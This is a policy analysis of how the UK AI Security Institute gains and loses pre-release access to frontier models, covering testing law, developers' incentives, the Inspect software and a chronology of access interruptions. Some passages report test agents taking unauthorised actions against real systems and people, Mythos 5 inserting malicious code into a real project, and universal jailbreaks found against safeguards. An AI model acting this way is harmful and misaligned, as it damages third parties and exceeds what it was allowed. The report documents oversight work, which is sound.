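A third view of AISI's future starts from the fact that no agreement like Trident's protects the institute's access to models. People who hold this view accept that British testing is good, and they want Britain to turn its expertise into things that nobody else can withdraw, such as a legal duty to submit models for testing, or standards and software that other testers come to rely on. Most of them care more about public safety or human rights than about British leverage, but their proposals would affect what a developer loses by shutting AISI out.

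### Ministers and a testing law

Labour once planned a bill that would have made AI companies submit their large language models to the institute for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers delayed it until at least the summer of 2025 because they worried that regulation would discourage American investors. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Liz Kendall had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill. A month later an official said that a single bill was probably unsuitable, as Hersey (2026) reported in *UK 'working with the community' on AI regulation, says govt official*.

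Narayan defended the voluntary system on 8 July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release. Narayan said he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing, but he cared more about the outcome than the mechanism. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had pre-deployment access because a law required it. Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, he said. It had gained that access by building a capable institute, so he wanted to know why compulsion would work better.

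This was a reasonable argument in July, although Narayan called the access "very tenuous". According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), news broke eleven weeks later of the White House's request to developers, and access took 17 days to return. AISI was as capable as before, but that was no longer enough to secure access. A statute might not have secured it either, because Britain could have punished the companies for complying but could not have made Washington withdraw the request.

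In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). British law applies mainly once an AI system is in use, and regulators can neither test a system before release nor block it. The committee wanted to require prior approval for high-risk systems in some cases and to give the regulator power to punish wrongdoing, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

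The committee focused mostly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. A bill addressing these harms could pass and still do little for AISI. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, made a proposal more relevant to AISI's problem. It called for a regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

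The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense because if the whole G20 adopted the same duty, Washington could hardly single Britain out for it, and developers could not avoid it by skipping one medium-sized market.

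Making the British law wait for an international agreement would let any large country delay it by refusing to sign. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, so a law that waited for it would probably not take effect before 2028.

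Ministers have ways to act sooner. Burnham told MPs that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could be used to add requirements, though it does not deal with the wider problems of AI. In September the government rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A duty to let AISI test the most capable models might count as such a measure.

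### What the law would have to settle

A testing law has to specify which models it covers. Parliament could set a threshold in computing power, as the EU has done. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can work out that figure before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

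A threshold based on capability would fit the purpose better. An American bill described in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set such thresholds. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold, and a developer that tests its own model effectively decides whether the law applies to it. Britain could avoid this by using a computing-power threshold to trigger a short test by AISI, and requiring a full test only if the results were worrying.

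Parliament would also have to choose what triggers the duty. The earliest possible trigger is training, but a duty on training in Britain would apply to almost no developers, as a dispute about copyright shows. At the Labour Party conference, Narayan said copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model of the usual kind in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the position. Developers that train on unlicensed material risk being sued, but the law does not forbid them from training. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

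A testing duty would naturally apply when a company offers a model to British customers, but that would miss models that companies use only in-house, which AISI has warned MPs about. Parliament could extend the duty to any model used inside a company that does business in Britain, but it would then claim authority over what happens in a Californian office.

The kind of access matters just as much. Testers could be given an ordinary customer's login, a version with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the parameters. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) adds that the law would have to specify whether it covers only the model or also agents, which are models that can act using tools, passwords and a network connection. In AISI's cyber tests in July, some agents with internet access took unauthorised actions against real people and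 systems. A question-and-answer test would probably have missed this behaviour. But a law that required testing agents with internet access would also have to specify who pays for any damage the tests cause.

Parliament could guarantee AISI a minimum number of days to test a model, which would be fairly easy to write into law. Maynard told Narayan that AISI had only interim results for two Anthropic models because its testing time had been compressed, and that it had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models. Even so, a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to cut testing time.

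A duty also needs a penalty for refusal. A developer might treat a fine based on British sales as a cost of doing business. A fine based on worldwide sales would be a stronger deterrent, but Britain might struggle to collect it from a company with few British assets. A ban on sales would be a heavier punishment, but British customers would lose access to the product.

A law that only compelled testing would not give Britain the power to act on the results. Narayan agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop dangerous models from being released, and said the same was true of capable Chinese models. The release conditions that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants would give Britain the inspection right that ranks highest on the scale of governance seats, at least for models sold in Britain.

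### How a developer might respond

A developer facing such a law could comply, release the model later in Britain than elsewhere, withhold it from Britain, or ask the US government to object. Its choice would depend partly on the size of the British market. Britain produces roughly 3 per cent of the world's economic output, and its share of AI spending may be somewhat higher.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model earns £100m a week worldwide for 26 weeks before a better one replaces it. The British test adds a two-week delay, and the developer never recovers the sales lost in that time. The table compares a country that accounts for 4 per cent of the developer's sales with a bloc that accounts for 20 per cent.

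| Developer's response | Sales lost if the market is 4% of the total | Sales lost if the market is 20% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release everywhere by two weeks | £200m | £200m |
| Delay it only in the market that requires the test | £8m | £40m |
| Never release it in that market | £104m | £520m |

In both cases the easiest response is to release the model elsewhere first and delay it in the market that requires the test. AISI would then test the model only after people in other countries had begun using it. A hacker abroad could use it to attack a British hospital during those two weeks, so the test would lose much of its value as a warning.

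Parliament could close this gap by requiring developers who want to sell a model in Britain to have it tested before releasing it anywhere in the world. But delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer £200m, while leaving the British market would cost £104m, so it would leave. The larger bloc could make the same demand more successfully, because leaving its market would cost the developer £520m. On these assumptions, a two-week delay everywhere is cheaper than withdrawal only if the market accounts for more than about 7.7 per cent of worldwide sales.

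Developers are more likely to accept a British test if it doesn't delay a model's release. They already spend time checking models beforehand, and AISI's standard tests take between a few days and two weeks. If AISI worked alongside the company's own staff, compliance might cost almost nothing in lost sales. Access to the British market is probably valuable enough for developers to accept that, but Britain would find it much harder to insist on several weeks of extra testing.

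Google would find it awkward to defy a British law while running its AI laboratory in London and selling many other products to British customers. A company that sells little except its models would find it easier to leave. Developers would also know that British businesses and public services would press ministers to back down if they lost access to the best models.

A developer could easily ask Washington to object, and could do so while taking any of the other courses. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the American government access to certain models before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI. A British law requiring a test by a fixed date could clash with that scheme if the American review ran late. Ministers would then have to decide whether to punish a company for following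 its own government's wishes.

### The European comparison

The EU has a bigger market than Britain, and its AI Act gives the European Commission powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, and it can require access to the model to do so. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

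On 24 August the Commission's AI Office used its new powers to formally ask leading developers for details of their security practices, according to Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026). This is a modest start, and a few months is too soon to judge the law. But the Act does not require a company to let the Commission test its model before release. The EU can punish a developer that refuses to cooperate, while Britain has had earlier and closer contact with the models.

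Britain could adopt the European rules and add its market to the EU's, which would make withdrawal much more expensive for a developer. The government told Bloomberg in November that it did not intend to align with the Act, according to European Pravda. An unnamed official also warned Bloomberg that Trump might respond to alignment by blocking AISI from testing the models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

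This is one anonymous official's fear, and ministers have other reasons to avoid the European rules, including economic growth. If the official is right, AISI's access gives Washington leverage over Britain. The more ministers value the early warnings they get from AISI, the more reluctant they will be to pass a law that might provoke Washington into cutting off that access.

### Compulsion and cooperation

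Compulsion could also damage AISI's relations with the developers. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it cannot easily make the company's engineers explain an odd result or put extra work into a special version for the testers. Developers have been willing to show AISI their weaknesses partly because it is not a regulator. If its findings could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to approve everything its engineers told AISI.

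Parliament could reduce this problem by having AISI carry out the tests and another body impose penalties. It could also allow compulsion only against a company that refused a reasonable voluntary arrangement. Companies that already cooperate would notice little difference, but refusing would have a legal consequence that it lacks today.

Narayan seems open to something like this, but only after the voluntary system has failed. He told Paul Sandle of Reuters in August that Britain would look at regulation if that seemed a better way to protect the public. But a bill takes months to pass, and the government would be starting one just when AISI had lost access to the newest models. A reserve power would be more useful if Parliament had already passed it. It might still anger Washington, but probably less than a duty that applied to every American developer from the start.

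### Inspect

Britain can also try to make its methods so widely used that other testers would find it inconvenient to do without them. Its best candidate is Inspect, the testing software that AISI released for free in 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then gives the model the tasks and records what happens. AISI says the software can handle long conversations, let the model use tools and have another AI model mark the answers.

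In November 2024 AISI published dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, and it later added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. Another tool, Inspect Scout, helps testers search the long records that agents leave. In June 2026 AISI also released parts of the system its own researchers use to run evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

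This popularity gives AISI some influence over how people test. Small technical choices can change a result. For example, AISI found that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use. If a widely used test comes with a particular limit, many testers will probably keep it, and the limit AISI chose may determine which side of a danger threshold a model falls on. Shared software also makes it easier for institutes in different countries to repeat and check one another's work.

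Inspect does not give AISI control, because it is open-source and anyone may copy the code, change it and keep using it without British permission. If AISI tried to use the software as a bargaining chip, the American testing centre could keep its copy and maintain it with its own programmers. AISI decides what goes into the official version, which is useful as long as other testers think it is doing the job well. They would be less likely to think so if the official version began to serve British diplomatic aims.

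Charging for Inspect or restricting its use would probably make matters worse. AISI would gain something to withhold, but other institutes would have a reason to switch tools, and Britain would lose the influence it gained by giving the software away. Britain's practical leverage comes from the tests other institutes have built and the staff they have trained around Inspect. Switching would be inconvenient, but another government could accept that if it had a good enough reason.

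### Accredited British firms

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose building an industry on this foundation. They want AISI to become less dependent on early access to frontier models and to support Britain's AI assurance firms, which check AI systems on behalf of customers, developers or governments. Narayan had already named a wider assurance sector as one of three ways the government was promoting responsible AI (Hansard, May 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri would involve AISI much more directly in that sector. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's present job and need a political decision.

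Under the plan, AISI would help decide what a firm must be able to do before it can test AI for sensitive uses, such as running critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks the competence of testing laboratories and certifiers, would approve firms that met these requirements. Government buyers would then have a list of approved testers, and private customers could take the approval as a sign of quality. Inspect would become the industry's standard software, which would lower costs for new firms. British firms would have an advantage because they could hire people who already knew Inspect and work with the team improving it.

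A power company buying an AI system might, for example, insist on a report from an approved British firm. The developer would have to let that firm examine the product or lose the sale. Britain would be using its position as a customer, so it would not need a general testing law. The firm would test a product already on offer to British buyers, so AISI would not need access to a model months before its release. This arrangement could survive a quarrel with Washington better than pre-deployment access could, though a developer might still decide that a small contract was not worth the trouble.

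Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection that the assurance market could be worth up to $276bn worldwide by 2030, and a government estimate that the British industry could be worth nearly £20bn a year by then with the right support. They put the industry's present contribution at more than £1bn a year and 12,500 jobs, so it would have to roughly double every year from 2026 to 2030 to meet that estimate. The £11m public fund they mention for new assurance technology looks small for that much growth.

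AISI would also have to write requirements for a science that it said was too young to certify a model as safe. An approved firm could truthfully report that the particular attacks it tried had failed, but customers might read the report as a promise of safety. If the developer paid for the work, the firm would have a reason to test leniently. If AISI promoted British firms while testing the companies that might hire them, other governments would have more reason to question its neutrality.

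Even if the industry prospered, Britain might not become harder to replace. Accreditation lets a customer trust any firm that meets the standard, and countries often agree to recognise one another's accredited laboratories so that exporters do not have to repeat every test. Such agreements would help British firms sell abroad, but they would also let a Canadian or Japanese firm do the same work. An American company could also buy the best British firms, as Google bought DeepMind.

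Britain's influence would be more secure if foreign laws or contracts named a standard that AISI had written. Another country would then have to change its own rules to remove the British contribution, which is harder than ignoring a British report. But countries that adopt a standard usually want a say in revising it. Narayan has already said that Britain will work with India and other countries on technical standards, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. Britain's share of the finished standard will shrink as more countries take part.

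## Who has granted and withheld access to models, 2023 to 2026

The legal duties and British standards that could make AISI harder to shut out do not exist yet, so it can test closed models only if their developers agree. They have agreed, with interruptions, since early 2024. The interruptions show how reliable this arrangement is and whether a developer or the American government is more likely to end it.

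### What a tester may see

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access to AI models. With black-box access, a tester can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internal workings, such as its raw reasoning or the probability it gave to each possible next word. It can also include permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers the parameters, the training data and the developer's internal findings and design documents.

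RUSI published the framework after workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. It rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access. The risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. A developer can use the ratings to choose precautions, such as a login that expires, instead of refusing access.

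Deeper access to a model generally allows better testing but makes a leak more damaging. Hurel and colleagues cite research suggesting that black-box testers may misjudge why a model gave a particular answer, because they cannot see how it works. Developers worry that outsiders with deeper access could copy or expose their most valuable property. But according to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a careful government tester probably adds little to the risk.

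The matrix fits AISI only roughly. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, and AISI is a government body without a regulator's powers. Its three levels mainly measure how much of the model a tester can see, whereas AISI often needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which a developer can supply without revealing how the model works. That version lets AISI test what the model could do for a hacker who got past the safeguards, but a stolen login to it would be far more dangerous than an ordinary customer's. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the work on the matrix.

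| What the tester gets | What it helps to find out | Known recipients |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's login | How the released product behaves | Any customer |
| A version with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past them | AISI, with Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| The model's raw reasoning | Whether the model recognised a risk before acting | AISI, with Mythos 5 |
| Earlier versions, source code and training data | How the model came to behave as it does | Four private evaluators working with OpenAI |

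When AISI tested Mythos 5, it had access well beyond what a paying customer gets. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it uses on its general-release models. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI's researchers also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it answers or acts.

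Some private evaluators will get more access than AISI. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four firms can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI wants them to study its internal systems over a long period, which is a different job from checking a model before release. AISI could not do such a study without the information about training that, according to the New York Times, its researchers do not receive.

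### The promises of 2023 and the slow start

The companies agreed at Bletchley that testing was important, but that agreement did not commit any of them to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Their earlier promise to give the Taskforce priority access was firmer, but it left room for argument about what access meant and when it should begin.

By February 2024, AISI was reporting that it had begun testing models before deployment. But Politico reported that spring, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute access first. Anthropic, which had released new models in March, had not yet allowed pre-release testing either.

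Two executives explained their companies' reluctance on the record. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although his company was working with AISI on how to do it. The companies seem to have made these decisions without pressure from Washington.

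The American government helped Britain in 2024. According to AISI, the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed on 2 April to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. In November, just over a year after the Bletchley summit, they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1.

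The partnership probably made it easier for the companies to agree. A developer that preferred to deal with its own government could admit the British testers to the same exercise instead of going through the process twice. Clegg's objection to satisfying every country separately would then be weaker. But if Britain got in partly because the American institute had invited it, it was likely to have trouble when Washington became less welcoming. Less than two and a half years later, the White House asked companies to withhold models despite the agreement to share access.

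### The agreements with developers

AISI's testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are voluntary. The British government has published the memoranda of understanding it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They cover much besides testing, including the use of AI in public services, and neither is legally binding. In December 2025 AISI announced a memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it described as a research agreement.

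The practical terms of testing do not seem to be public, such as how many days AISI gets, which version of the model it receives and what happens if the developer changes the model afterwards. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company that sends a model late has broken a commitment or done what the agreement allows. The EU has a similar problem with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that "sufficient access" remains ambiguous.

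Without detailed terms, the companies' conduct is the best guide. After the slow start, they cooperated for most of the period. Anthropic gave AISI its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and then a newer version, and AISI had published its results for the newer version by mid-May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic was not legally required to share either model.

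### Washington restricts the models

In June 2026 the American government began to control who could use these models. The Commerce Department, citing national security, issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the order by 30 June, after weeks of negotiation. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but Kumari reports that it restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

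The order applied to foreign nationals, which on the face of it included AISI's staff. It is unclear whether they lost access while the order was in force. AISI had tested Fable before its release, and in July it was running cyber tests on Mythos 5, so any interruption was short. AISI also had access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was otherwise offering it mainly to approved American organisations. The US government does not seem to have objected to British testers in particular at the time.

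The White House was also asking OpenAI to restrict a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of partners approved by the government. Axios relied on one anonymous source, but there is other evidence. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, citing The Information's account of a memo, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied, though Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

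In July, two anonymous sources told CNBC that the lists of partners to which Anthropic and OpenAI offered their most capable cyber models would now also need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government did not approve AI releases and that companies took part voluntarily. But a few weeks earlier, Altman had described in his memo the government approving individual customers, which makes that denial harder to accept.

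Developers also had more reason than in 2024 to treat a voluntary government request as an instruction. Trump's executive order in June only asked companies to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release, but the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two products from all its customers.

Britain's task was harder because it was unclear whom it needed to persuade. The Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, while White House offices dealt with OpenAI, so British ministers could win over one office and still be blocked by another. CNN's Gold found that the companies themselves were confused about who was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told the network that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

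### Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests

Developers still interrupted testing for their own reasons. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations from 23 July, apparently for safety. During AISI's cyber test that month, Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, and other Anthropic models had reached real systems in other tests. Anthropic described the halt in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

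The pause applied to outside testers in general, so it was not a judgement on AISI. But it shows that a developer can stop testing just when the results become alarming. In this case there was a good argument for stopping, because another test could have harmed somebody. However, a company that wanted to avoid embarrassing results could make the same argument, and an outside tester would have trouble proving it insincere.

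Anthropic did not permanently cut off AISI's access to Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which AISI tested the model in simulated copies of the July test. AISI and Anthropic published their investigations on 23 October. It is unclear when Anthropic resumed external cyber tests more generally.

### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

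Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. According to ITPro, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Similar American organisations got to test the model.

In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that it talked to Anthropic and other companies every day, according to ITPro. The letter is the best evidence that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, since most other accounts of that month's refusals rely on anonymous officials.

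Who made the decision is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic publicly announced that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad, as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The U.S. government was probably involved, since Anthropic would hardly need to coordinate with Washington over a decision that was entirely its own.

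Butcher goes further and writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. The dates leave some doubt about this, because Politico first reported the White House's request to the companies on 24 September, more than three weeks after the launch. Anthropic may have received the request long before then, or it may have held the model back on its own initiative after its experience in June.

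OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, while dealing with the same administration in the same weeks, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. American testers might have finished with Astra sooner. Or Anthropic, having just lost two products to an export-control order, might have been more careful than OpenAI about giving a new one to foreigners. Either way, Washington had not yet cut off AISI's access completely.

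### The request to withhold new models

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior administration official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

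The explanation is reasonable up to a point, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to the systems it might attack, and a government would want to repair its own systems first. It is a weaker reason for excluding AISI, which exists to find and report such dangers and had handled earlier models of this kind.

Nobody has confirmed the request on the record, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, so anonymous officials from both governments gave the same account. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions, according to Stan. The Indian Express notes that ministers never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. A spokesperson for the institute said it continued to work closely with the American government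 and both companies.

The White House had asked for AISI's access to be delayed until the American review was over. Such a delay can easily amount to a refusal when the purpose is to test a model before its release. If a developer submits a model 30 days before release, as Trump's order asks, and the American review takes 20 days, AISI has ten days left, which is enough for most of its standard tests. If the review takes all 30, AISI gets the model on the same day as the first customers.

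The request did not stop AISI from publishing what it had already learned. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) presented AISI's results on 29 September, five days after Politico's story. AISI can therefore keep publishing results for a few weeks after losing access, but it would soon run out of new models to report on.

### What returned in October

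The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan made the official announcement in his speech the next day but was less specific, naming only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House's reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing their models. Google had also announced Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, although few people could use it at first.

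Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of its reversal. That is how long the public knew about AISI's problem. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, and the problem may have begun even earlier if the White House made its request before the launch.

The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and Narayan gave some of the credit to the King's summit. Both explanations may be right, but they come from the British side, which had an interest in claiming a diplomatic success. American testers may simply have finished with the models. However, Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, described the reversal of a policy that had required prior White House approval, which suggests a real change.

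The next model would show whether Washington had changed its policy or only finished its review. If the policy had changed, AISI should have been able to test new models in time for their release; otherwise, it would have had to wait again.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing Anthropic models

OpenAI soon provided some evidence of a real change. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's risks and safeguards, is dated 17 November, four days after the tests ended. OpenAI confirmed that AISI had received an early version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

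This is better evidence than anything ministers said in October, since both the tester and the developer confirm it. It also shows the limits of what AISI got in return. Four days is near the short end of the range for its standard tests, and too short for the weeks of closer examination it likes to give a much more capable model. AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the system card. OpenAI and British ministers could have learned of them sooner, but companies defending their networks got the public warning after the model was on sale.

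There is no comparable evidence for a new Anthropic model. The joint publication in October concerned Mythos 5, which AISI had been testing in July. The AI commentator Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, but neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said whether AISI tested it before release. Companies do not always announce such tests immediately, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that Anthropic refused access.

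As of early December, there was also no public confirmation that AISI had ever received Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph's report does not settle the matter, because it concerned unreleased models and Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 six weeks earlier. Narayan's announcement does not show that AISI had recovered everything it lost in September.

### Developer or Washington

The table sets out each interruption, who caused it and how it ended.

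| Interruption | Who decided | Reason given | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release models without British tests, early 2024 | The developers | Too many national testers (Meta); difficult in practice (Anthropic) | Anthropic and OpenAI took part in US–UK tests by the end of the year |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | National security | Negotiations with Anthropic |
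| Pause in external cyber tests, from 23 July 2026 | Anthropic | Apparently safety, after models attacked real systems | Unclear |
| AISI does not receive Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, probably with Washington involved | None to AISI, according to Bloomberg | No public sign that it has ended |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models withheld, September 2026 | White House | American government should test first | Reportedly, British lobbying |

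Developers were the main obstacle in 2024, and they can still stop testing without anyone's permission. Since June 2026, the US government has mattered more, mainly because it can act on several companies at once. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI could still study GPT-6 Astra and learn roughly what the best models could do. The White House's request covered both companies' new models, so AISI would have had to rely on Google, whose parent is also American, and on open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier.

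Washington also has more leverage over developers than AISI does. It regulates their exports, so a developer that offends it may lose foreign customers, while one that offends AISI loses a useful tester. Even a company that values British testing highly may therefore decide that it is not worth a quarrel with Washington. This helps to explain why Anthropic, which had shared its most dangerous model with AISI in April, would not discuss its September refusal with Politico.

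In the opposite case, a developer would want to keep AISI out while Washington was content to let it in. The American government could press the developer to cooperate, as it effectively did through the joint tests of 2024, but the October reversal only permitted developers to cooperate. They still decide how many days AISI has, whether it can see the model's reasoning and whether it learns anything about training. These decisions may affect the quality of an ordinary test more than anything the White House does.

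Britain has had some success with both developers and Washington, but it has to approach them differently. Developers have responded to the usefulness of AISI's tests, which AISI can maintain by doing good work. In Washington, ministers had to make their case to an administration whose own testers want to go first. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes former officials as saying that the American testing centre has begun to report informally to a White House office, which may bring those testers closer to the president. If so, how soon AISI can test a new model will depend even more on relations between London and Washington at the time.

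## What British tests have found and what changed as a result

AISI's access gives Britain influence only if somebody acts on its test results. A developer might fix the model or stop or delay a release. A finding can also put a problem on the political agenda. There is good evidence that British tests have led to fixes and some evidence that they have shaped political debate, but there is no public record of a developer delaying a release because of a British test.

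### Repairs to safeguards

AISI's staff attack a model's safeguards and record how much expert effort it takes to get past them. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works for many different harmful requests. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, they had found one in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

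The same work showed some progress. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests that could help someone misuse biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new attack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, which is correct for those two systems. But developers defend against biological misuse more heavily than most other kinds, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. It also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Safeguards seemed to improve mainly where developers worked on them, so testers can make a difference by showing developers where that work is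 needed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this process in the most detail. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. CEPA wrote that OpenAI fixed every weakness AISI found. OpenAI was a little more cautious, writing that some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its rules, and some to further training of the software that monitors for misuse.

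By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, according to OpenAI. AISI's staff could still find universal attacks, but doing so set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for trying.

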